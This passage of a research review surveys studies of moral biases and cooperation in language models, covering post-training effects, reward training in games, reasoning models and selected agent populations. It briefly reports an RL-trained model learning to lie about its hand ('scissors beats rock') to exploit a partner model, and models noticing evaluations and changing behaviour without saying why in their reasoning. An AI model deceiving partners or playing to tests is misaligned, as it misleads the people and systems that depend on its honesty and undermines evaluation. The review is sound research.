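Itzhak and colleagues, whose swap of instructions between two base models was cited earlier as evidence for pretraining, tried to separate the effects of the base model, the instruction data and chance on a model's biases. The random seed introduces chance by setting the order of the training examples and the starting values of the weights that fine-tuning adds. They first repeated the same fine-tuning with three seeds. Some biases stayed stable, while others were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Averaged over the seeds, the bias scores had correlations of only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions. A single fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence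 of how its training data affect its biases.

After swapping the instructions, they treated each fine-tuned model's 32 bias scores as a point in space and measured the distances between the points. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. Models trained on the same instructions were 1.24 apart, and those trained on different instructions were 1.28 apart. Fine-tuned versions of two other base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, also grouped by base. So the base model affected the biases more than the choice of instructions did, though neither grouping was tight.

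Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining. Their design supports a narrower claim, because it compares models fine-tuned on different instructions but doesn't compare them with models that weren't fine-tuned. For example, if two base models score 0 and 0.1 on some bias, and any fine-tuning adds 0.4, the fine-tuned models will score 0.4 and 0.5 whichever instructions they received. The scores will group perfectly by base model, even though fine-tuning produced most of the bias in both.

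Comparisons of base models with their finished versions are more direct:

| Study | Base model | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheung and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | No strong omission bias or "no" bias | Both biases, strongly |
| Raiyan, Llama 3 70B | Gives Rokia $0.86 more | Gives Rokia $0.99 more |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5 in five sizes | The starting point for each size | More benevolent in four sizes, slightly less in one |
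| Itzhak and colleagues, T5 and OLMo, three reasoning biases | Scores between −0.03 and 0.09 | T5 between 0.17 and 0.50, OLMo between −0.32 and 0.53 |

Most of these results suggest that post-training determines how strong a bias is, and sometimes its direction. Raiyan's result is the exception, despite the paper's claim that tuning amplifies the effect. The effect size d about triples, from 0.47 to 1.38, but the dollar gap grows by only 13 cents, so d rises mainly because the tuned model's answers vary less. The tuned model also gave Rokia the full five dollars on average, and this ceiling may hide a larger change.

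The smaller base Llama in Raiyan's study often failed to follow the answer format, so its result means little. Cheung and colleagues also tested Centaur, which should not have this problem because it is a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on about ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Dolan reports that Centaur lacked the two strong biases too, so fine-tuning on human choices had a very different effect from fine-tuning for chat.

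The two bodies of evidence are compatible if the base model determines much of how models differ from one another, while post-training moves them in a common direction. The kind of post-training may matter too. Itzhak and colleagues used only worked examples, whereas developers of chat models also use people's ratings of answers. Maier, who co-wrote the omission study, told Dolan that efforts to align the model for chat "induced the biases". Raters may favour cautious advice and warm words about a suffering child. A model trained on such ratings learns what people approve of in an assistant, which can differ from what they would do themselves. But none of these experiments isolated the effect of the ratings, and a base model and its chat version differ in many other ways.

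### Wording, memory and the limits of copying

Small changes in presentation can alter a model's moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. A model that imitates people should give different answers when the prompt specifies a different persona, but people's moral views don't depend on whether a case is labelled "Case 1" or "(A)".

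The scenario can matter even more than the labels. The identifiable victim effect in Raiyan's models was 0.14 in an experiment about famine relief. In another about medical treatment, it ranged from 0.99 to 1.26 depending on where the victim lived. So a single effect size, such as twice the human one, describes how a model responds to a particular prompt.

Models may also recognise the test. Rokia appears in a well-known paper and in many later accounts of it, and when Raiyan asked about the effect directly, 94.5% of the answers defined it correctly. Recognition could push a model towards the published result or towards the answer that a psychologist would call unbiased. GPT-5.2's preference for the statistical victims might be an example of the latter. Recall of the published findings can't fully explain the results, because the models got the effect of the warning backwards. *Comparing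 AI and human moral reasoning* also gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact questions that people had answered. This makes the comparison fair, but the models may have recognised any questions that had already been published.

Testing models on new material reduces this problem. Liu changed the names and details in the victim stories, and the models still showed the bias in the simpler story. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that both people and language models blame driverless cars more than human drivers for identical harm. The pattern held in a new crash scenario that the training text was unlikely to include. A model that had only memorised old test items would not have shown this pattern, so the result is good evidence that models learn a human tendency they can apply to new cases.

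"Copies statistically" therefore describes the direction of models' biases better than their strength. It fits the survey answers, where the average difference from people was small, and it may fit the base version of Llama 3 70B. That model's gap of 86 cents lies between the $1.66 of the famous study and the near-zero effect in a later replication, and a mixture of popular accounts and ordinary behaviour might produce a gap of roughly that size. But the result comes from one model and is only modestly significant (p = .027). None of these studies checked how often writers favour the single victim in comparable text, so the idea of statistical copying remains untested.

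The description does not fit the habit of answering no, which people barely have, or the models that preferred the statistical victims. Omission bias is also a poor marker of imitation, because the base version of Llama 3.1 learned from an enormous amount of human text without acquiring a strong omission bias. The bias appeared in the version that Meta trained for chat.

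## Does training on reward produce reciprocity or defection?

If reward produces strategic cooperation, a language model trained on its own payoff should learn to cooperate with partners who can reciprocate. Unlike the small networks in earlier experiments, it has already read many accounts of favours returned and cheats punished, so it might learn to reciprocate where a model without that knowledge would not.

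### Language models trained on their own payoffs

Piche and colleagues tested this with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played ten-round games against itself and received only its own payoff as reward. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers removed the game's name and called the moves A and B, so that a model could not simply recall textbook discussions of it.

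In the other two games, players divide items they value differently. Split No-Comm uses hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins, and each has a private rock-paper-scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends a message, then states how many coins they want. If the players ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

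If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing and the other asks for all ten coins, they get 0 and 100 points respectively. If both ask for all ten, they get five coins each, worth 5 points to the player with the losing hand and 50 to the other. Since each player is equally likely to hold the winning hand, both average 50 points a round with restraint and 27.5 with greed. In any single round, though, the player with the losing hand gains 5 points by being greedy, and the partner loses 50.

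The training method compared each payoff with the average from other games that began with the same random draws. Models from all three families became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started above the level of mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

This counts against the simple version of the prediction, because the models earned 1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma when they could have earned 3. The fixed length of the games doesn't explain it, since Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length. The likelier cause is self-play. By the earlier calculation, reciprocity scores higher than defection in games of ten expected rounds if just one partner in 17 reciprocates, but a model that plays itself has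 no dependable reciprocator to learn from, because its partner changes whenever it does.

### An update that takes the partner into account

Piche and colleagues then kept the payoffs and changed the training rule to one called Advantage Alignment. An advantage is the amount by which a player's payoff from a given round onwards beats the average in the comparison games. Ordinary training strengthens or weakens the agent's move in round t in proportion to A₁(t), the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

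A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × S(t), where S(t) = Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over the earlier rounds k

A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the same round, so it measures whether the move was good or bad for the partner. S(t) measures how well the agent has been doing lately. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so recent rounds count more than older ones. The number β sets the strength of the added term, and β = 0 gives ordinary training.

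For the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the partner defects in the first round and the agent's advantage is −2, S in the second round is 0.9 × −2 = −1.8. If the agent then cooperates and gives the partner an advantage of +2, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × −1.8 = −1.62, which makes cooperation less likely in that situation. If the agent instead defects and the partner's advantage is −2, the term is +1.62, which makes defection more likely. When the agent's first-round advantage is +2, both signs flip. The agent therefore learns to help its partner after good rounds and to hurt it after bad ones, much as tit-for-tat does.

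The added term is based on self-interest rather than a taste for fairness. Its derivation assumes that the partner tends to choose whatever is most valuable to the partner, so an agent can raise its own future payoff by making the partner's helpful moves worthwhile. However, the method needs the partner's advantages during training, which rival companies would be unlikely to share. It also builds in the link between past treatment and present help. Its success shows that language models can learn reciprocity while pursuing their own payoffs, but they did not discover that link through ordinary reward.

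With the term, Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 2.96 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma over three runs. Removing only the term lowered the average to 1.0 in every run. A term that is too strong can backfire, because agents can increase its value by making their own advantages negative.

Piche and colleagues also trained eight agents for each game and paired them with unconditional cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated, although defecting would have earned them 5 points a round instead of 3. They had probably never learned that some partners don't retaliate, because they trained only against current and past versions of themselves. In the splitting games, the agents took some advantage of the cooperators, earning 134 points a round to the cooperators' 103 in Split No-Comm and 45 to 37 in Trust-and-Split.

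Two of the eight runs in each splitting game still ended in greed, which accounts for part of that exploitation. In Split No-Comm, full cooperation earns each player about 128 points, while a constant defector earns 142 against an unconditional cooperator, who gets 68. Against two constant defectors and six full cooperators, an unconditional cooperator would average 113 points, so the greedy runs could explain more than half of its loss. In the failed runs, the models' language also drifted until they no longer followed the required format. All three runs with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed text.

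### The same learner with different partners

In the most informative experiment, Piche and colleagues froze agents that had learned to reciprocate through Advantage Alignment, then used ordinary reward training to train new agents against them on the new agents' own payoffs alone. The new agents learned to cooperate because no other strategy would have earned them more.

When the frozen partner was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI set to low reasoning effort, the same kind of training produced exploitation. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the learner began to earn more at its partner's expense. One tactic was to claim that scissors beat rock, so it must have the winning hand and should get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and spent its reasoning on arithmetic instead of on whether its partner was lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model,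 also produced exploitation. The models that trained against themselves had been truthful about their hands, so reward for winning coins does not always teach lying, but it did here because lying won more coins.

Changing the reward instead of the partner led agents to cooperate with each other but did not protect them from exploitation. In Trust-and-Split, agents rewarded for the sum of both players' payoffs earned 49.9 points a round with each other, almost the maximum. Against agents rewarded only for their own payoffs, they earned 17.5 while their opponents earned 50.6.

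### Reasoning models in early 2025

Developers also train reasoning models with reward, but mostly for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Comparing these models with ordinary ones therefore addresses a different question, whether rewarding models for solving problems also makes them play games more self-interestedly.

Li and Shirado compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials of each game. In their public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or contribute them to a pot that doubles, so a contributor gets back half of what it puts in. The models are now several generations old, and their scores are best read as history:

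| Ordinary version → reasoning version | Cooperation in the public goods game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Average gift as dictator, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 41 → 32 |

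Li and Shirado's term for the pattern, "calculated greed", fits some of the results better than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour hardly changed in the two social dilemmas. DeepSeek V3 already defected almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma before it was turned into a reasoning model. All four reasoning versions still gave away more than a quarter of their points in the dictator game, where an agent concerned only with its own payoff would give nothing.

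The punishment results fit self-interest even less well. When one stranger had taken points from another, o1 gave up points to punish the taker in 59 trials out of 100, and R1 did so in all 100. GPT-4o punished the taker in 98 and V3 in 95. An agent trained on its own payoff has no reason to punish a stranger it will never meet again. However, the prompts described future interaction as uncertain, so a model could have treated these games as the start of a longer interaction.

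Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. In mixed groups, GPT-4o cooperated less over the rounds, while o1 cooperated more. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50%. o1 earned more than GPT-4o within mixed groups, but all-GPT-4o groups earned over five times as much as all-o1 groups.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added sanctions to a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose a group with sanctions or a group without, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions could spend one token to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one.

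Ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. People in the experiment that inspired this design contributed 18.3. The least cooperative model, o1-mini, contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Its groups earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round, about what they would have earned if nobody had contributed, while GPT-4o's groups earned 48.1 out of a possible 52. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded.

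The results for o3-mini complicate the claim that reasoning makes models less cooperative. The model's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high setting only once, so the last figure is uncertain. But more reasoning also came with more punishment relative to reward, and the groups earned less.

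### Separating reasoning from reward training

OpenAI's further reward training of o1 could explain why it cooperates less than GPT-4o, but so could the long reasoning it writes out before answering. Li and Shirado tested the effect of reasoning alone by changing GPT-4o's prompt. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of public goods trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it had to write out 15 steps first. Five or six steps were enough to cause most of that drop. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by about 58%. The weights did not change, so further reward training cannot have caused these drops.

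Imitation might even explain Li and Shirado's results. A model that lists the payoffs and compares the options one by one is writing the kind of text in which an economist concludes that defection is best. On this view, the reasoning prompt moves the model from imitating one kind of human writing to imitating another. Li and Shirado did not test this, but it would explain why the change came so quickly.

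*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that when models were prompted to reason first in a public goods game, Mistral-7B's cooperation fell from 100% to 50.3% and Llama 4 Scout's from 69.7% to 45.8%. These were each model's largest drops in any game, so they overstate the typical effect. In simpler games, some larger models cooperated every time, with or without reasoning. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that step-by-step reasoning does not always stop larger models from tending to cooperate.

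Switching reasoning on had little effect on cooperation in two more recent models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a cooperation rate of 39.3% with thinking and 39.8% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 26.5% with thinking and 28.5% without it. These comparisons can't show what earlier reward training did, because it would affect both versions of each model.

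That requires comparing a model at successive stages of training. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, did so for seven families of open models. Each family had a base model, a version trained on worked examples, and a final version trained further on preferences or reward. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in seven games and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty. In the donation game, a player pays a cost to benefit each of two others:

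| Stage | Cooperation in the donation game, with forty rounds visible | Average change in cooperation across six games when visible history grows from two rounds to forty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 53–54% | −1.2 points |
| After worked examples | 13–16% | −8.1 points |
| After preferences or reward | 9–12% | −10.9 points |

Most of the decline in cooperation in the donation game occurred during training on worked examples, which is a form of imitation. Most of the growth in sensitivity to history occurred then too. The last stage increased the effect of a longer history by only 2.8 points, with an interval that includes zero. So a finished model can cooperate much less than its base model even when reward is not the main cause.

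The base models may also have been less cooperative than they look. In the donation game, they cooperated about half the time at every level of benefit, as a player choosing at random would. Part of the fall in cooperation after training on worked examples could then come from the models understanding the game better. Random choice can't fully explain the base models' behaviour, because they cooperated 70% to 87% of the time in two other games. The final training stage also mixes several methods, and rewarding good answers is a poor substitute for rewarding payoffs in these games.

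Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages of training. A late round of reinforcement learning aimed at instruction following made the models more cooperative. Training on a reward for something other than cooperation has no fixed effect on how cooperative a model becomes.

### Do models respond to the future?

A strategic agent should cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do this in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They told the models to maximise their score and stated the chance that each round would be the last. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if that chance is at most 50%, and tit-for-tat can if it is at most about 33%.

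| Chance that a round is the last | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o-mini cooperates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour closely matches the prediction. GPT-4o-mini's cooperation rate instead rose from 87% to 96%, probably because shorter games gave it fewer chances to retaliate. A game with a 75% chance of ending after each round lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so three-quarters of all moves are opening moves. A player that opens with cooperation and sometimes retaliates later will therefore cooperate more often in such games. GPT-4o-mini still failed to adjust its opening move to the odds of the game ending. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and the two models differ in far more than their reward training.

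Liu and colleagues told their models either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. In a game about sharing a limited resource, the prospect of more rounds increased restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 points after training on worked examples, and 25 points after later training on preferences or reward. This pattern would be expected if later training made models more strategic. But in the models that had completed this later training, the same prospect lowered cooperation by 4 points in the public goods game and raised it by only 4 points in the donation game.

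Affonso's tests show the response to a known ending more clearly, because Affonso told every model that the game had ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth and never cooperated in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 began at close to 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when its partner could no longer respond. Affonso puts the last-round cooperation rate for people at 10% to 20%.

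### Three ways of treating a partner

Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first three models were conditional cooperators. GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its partner did, which is a poor way to earn points from a partner who reciprocates. An agent successfully trained on its own payoff against tit-for-tat would have learned to cooperate, though constant defection may look like the product of reward. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated somewhat more with partners who had just defected, which makes little strategic sense.

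Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso found that the company behind a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most of the cheaper models played one another as well as fixed strategies, while the strongest models played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. A conditional cooperator's score depends heavily on its opponents, so the figures in the table are a better guide than the overall rates.

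Strategic reasoning can lead to defection by mistake. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1. They had it play 50 games against each of five fixed strategies and tracked, sentence by sentence, its beliefs about its partner. In one game against an unconditional cooperator, it cooperated for seven rounds, then defected for the remaining 23. In general, it started defecting once it was confident that a partner would always cooperate.

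Against tit-for-tat, the model ended almost half the rounds with the wrong belief about its partner. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly took its partner for a constant defector, although the partner was only copying its moves. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong answer, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. Its behaviour would look selfish to an observer, but it would have earned more by cooperating. And since this model learned its reasoning from R1's text, an agent that exploits a partner that never retaliates has not necessarily learned from reward itself.

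### Bargaining in 2026

Bargaining games give a cleaner measure of strategic generosity. An agent that gives only when it benefits should offer more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, than in the dictator game.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, put ten models in both roles and asked each for 150 decisions in every condition. Five offered more when the other player could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, offered more when the other player could not refuse. GPT-3.5 Turbo's result shows that a model can raise its offers when refusal is possible without being a reasoning model.

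In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek R1 came closest to the selfish player of economic theory. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game, most often offered one rupee in the ultimatum game, and wrote about how little it could offer without being refused. But it gave 28 points out of 100 in Li and Shirado's dictator game. The results may differ because Polachek and colleagues took their instructions from a field experiment worded to produce low offers.

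The gap is even larger for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemma trials but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's cooperation games. Li and Shirado described the cooperative move as giving points to a partner, whereas Affonso labelled the moves with neutral letters and had the players meet repeatedly. Repetition should have made an agent guided only by payoffs more cooperative, and the labels should have made no difference.

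In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 7.5% of the money for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. People usually offer 40% to 50%. Offering more than half is hard to explain as strategy, since an equal split is already likely to be accepted. Offers also depended on who was involved. With $10 to divide, Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% when it played for itself, but its offers were about 72 percentage points lower when it advised a human.

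Models that are reluctant to cooperate do not necessarily bargain harder. In Affonso's tests, models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total when they bargained with one another, whatever their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma. A single selfishness score would hide the difference between how a model bargains and how readily it cooperates.

Another weakness of these tests, which grows as models improve, is that a model may recognise them and play the way it thinks the testers want. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports that models fairly often mention that they may be in an evaluation. It also describes cases where a model's behaviour changed but its written reasoning did not clearly give the cause, so a model's explanation won't necessarily reveal that it was playing to the test.

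### When reward yields reciprocity

Only the training experiments by Piche and colleagues rewarded language models for their own payoffs in the games themselves, so they carry the most weight. The outcome depended mainly on the partner during training:

| Partner during training | Learner's reward or rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy that is also learning | Own payoff | Defection, even though mutual cooperation would earn more |
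| A fixed agent that reciprocates | Own payoff | Cooperation |
| A fixed agent that is easy to deceive | Own payoff | Exploitation, including lies |
| A copy that is also learning | Own payoff, with the Advantage Alignment term | Reciprocity in most runs |
| A copy that is also learning | Both players' payoffs added together | Cooperation that others can exploit |

Reward produces reciprocity when the learner's environment already includes retaliation, or when the training rule accounts for how the partner will respond. In support of the first condition, the small networks trained by Weis and colleagues learned to cooperate when half their games were against simple fixed strategies. The same reward favours exploitation if nobody retaliates, and it can leave all the learners worse off when everyone is learning at once.

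The natural next experiment would be to train a language model with a mixture of reciprocators, pushovers and constant defectors, in both one-shot and repeated games, so that it had a reason to tell them apart. If it then cooperated only where cooperation could increase its reward, that would support the original prediction much more strongly than results from any off-the-shelf model can. A commercial model's generosity could come from its base text, its worked examples, its raters or its reward for solving problems, and its developer usually doesn't publish enough to separate these sources.

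## Do selected populations of artificial agents become parochial?

Choi and Bowles's foragers and Hammond and Axelrod's coloured agents could only follow a few fixed rules. Researchers have since put neural networks and language models under selection, and these agents can behave in ways that nobody wrote into the simulation. Testing the prediction about parochialism requires inheritance, competing groups, and a record of how agents treat outsiders. Most experiments so far have inheritance but no competing groups, and hardly any record how agents treat outsiders.

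### Selecting a reward by what the group earns

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) combined reinforcement learning with selection at two levels. The agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples regrow more slowly when few are left nearby, so players who pick quickly ruin the orchard for everyone. A player can also give up 1 point to make another player lose 50.

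Each agent has a policy network, which chooses its moves, and a tiny reward network. The reward network takes in how much each of the five players has earned recently and produces a bonus or penalty. Training adds this to the points the agent earned in the game, so a suitable reward network can reward an agent when others do well. During play, reinforcement learning changes only the policy network. The reward network changes more slowly, as the program copies successful networks with small mutations.

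In one version, every agent had its own reward network, and the program copied the networks of agents with high individual scores. When these agents were matched with random partners, they did no better in Cleanup than agents without reward networks, whose total score settled at zero. They did only moderately better in Harvest. In another version, all five players in a game used the same reward network, drawn from a separate population. The program still selected policy networks by individual score, but reward networks by the five players' total score. These agents did as well as agents with a reward that researchers had designed by hand to promote cooperation.

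The Price equation suggests why sharing mattered. When a program forms groups of n at random, on average 1/n of the variance lies between groups, or one-fifth for groups of five. Altruism then spreads only if c/b is below one-fifth. In that case an altruist's own share of the benefit exceeds its cost, so the behaviour isn't altruism in any useful sense. When all five players share a reward network, there is no variation within the group, so a network spreads if it raises the group's total.

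Individual reward networks also worked well when Wang and colleagues matched cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors. This sorting did not help agents that had no reward network.

Reward networks compete through their groups' scores, but the groups never meet. After each game, the program draws five new players from a population of 50, and no label marks anyone as an insider. The reward networks had little to gain from treating one co-player differently from another, and the researchers say this is why the weights on players' earnings were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Selection by group success therefore produced cooperation among agents that had no outsiders to exclude.

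### A donor game over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) applied selection to language models that are now well out of date. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, each wrote a one-sentence strategy and then played 12 rounds. In each round, a donor chose how much of its wealth to give to a recipient, who received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. The donor could see what share of its wealth the recipient had given away in the previous round, what the agent who received that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps, but it saw only one past donation by the recipient itself.

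The six richest agents survived each generation. Six newcomers inherited the survivors' strategies as written advice, which they read and modified to write their own.

Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend. A randomly chosen Claude agent from the first generation opened by giving 40% of its wealth, and one from the tenth opened with 62%. The equivalent GPT-4o agents opened with 20% and 6%.

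Even with Claude, only three of the five runs became cooperative. Agents in those runs gave 50% to 54% on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid mutual defection, although five runs are too few to estimate that level.

In another version of the experiment, donors could pay to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's wealth. Under the same selection rule, Claude's populations became richer on average and Gemini's became much poorer, because Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in 0.06%.

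All 12 agents competed for the same six places, so each gift enriched a rival. The population had no groups that could win or lose together, so no partner was an outsider. Vallinder and Hughes propose dividing agents into subsets whose members mostly meet each other, which would be a step towards testing parochialism.

### When copying changes the trait

The newcomers in the donor game rewrote the strategies they inherited. This matters because the earlier form of the Price equation assumes that offspring inherit traits unchanged. Without that assumption, the equation for a single population is:

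w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[wδ]

Here δ is the difference between an offspring's trait and its parent's. The covariance measures selection, and the added term measures changes introduced in copying. If those changes tend to go in one direction, the average trait changes even when survival is unrelated to it.

Suppose that 12 agents give away 50% of their wealth on average, and an experimenter picks six survivors at random. If six newcomers adapt the survivors' strategies for their own use and give 10 percentage points more, the new average is 55%. If this happened at each of the nine handovers, the average would reach 95%. The results would look like the evolution of cooperation, even though the experimenter never selected agents for cooperating.

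Something like this may have happened in the donor game. In the best run for each model, Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Selection may also have contributed, since the survivors became more generous in six generations of the Claude run but only two of the GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes raise the possibility of biased copying, but their design can't measure how much it contributed.

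Pilgrim and colleagues dealt with this problem in October 2026 by adding a population without selection. Their populations each had 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In two simulated markets, agents that ran out of money disappeared, and Claude rewrote the prompts of highly profitable agents to create replacements. In the control population, the program removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents of their replacements at random too. The results are averages over ten runs:

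| Condition | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In the market that charged for tokens, each answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and each token written cost one unit. An agent that started with 1,000 units and wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round, so it went bankrupt in the fifth. Successful prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy collapsed because Claude needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers reliably. In eight of the ten runs, the entire final population descended from one founding prompt.

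Accuracy in the control rose by 29 points without any selection, about half the 57-point rise in the market that fined wrong answers. With ten runs, the rise in the control was not statistically significant, but it is large enough that rewriting alone may explain part of the rise in that market. In the market that charged per token, selection reduced accuracy even though rewriting may have been pushing it up.

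Pilgrim and colleagues' agents never interact, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about groups. It does suggest two ways to misinterpret a population that appears parochial. A model that tends to add a line about loyalty when it rewrites prompts could produce favouritism without selection. And if favouritism happens to be correlated with another trait, selection for that trait could increase favouritism even when no groups compete.

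### Copying the attitudes that pay

An experimenter can let successful users' choices spread instead of copying prompts. In Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-4o turned them into computer programs. Populations of 12 agents played matches of 1,000 rounds. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to leave copies, which inherited their attitude, and each run ended when only one attitude was left.

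With four agents of each attitude at the start, aggression would win a third of the runs by chance. With the simplest prompt, it won 14% of runs for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude, so selection generally worked against it. When eight of the 12 GPT-4o agents started as aggressive, aggression won 66% of runs, almost exactly the share expected by chance. Switching 10% of moves at random generally helped aggressive agents, perhaps because their opponents could no longer tell exploitation from accident.

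*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same research group, reports bleaker results. The researchers simulated 512 users, each with an assistant running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each assistant followed a strategy that its model had written to reflect either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude. After each generation, every user looked at another user chosen at random and might copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying was 50% if their payoffs were equal and rose to 73% for the largest possible gap.

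The assistants played 20-round games in random groups of four or 64. They saw only how many others had cooperated in earlier rounds, not which ones. One game was a public goods game with contributions doubled. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that recovers only if enough of them show restraint. Welfare below is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%):

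| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

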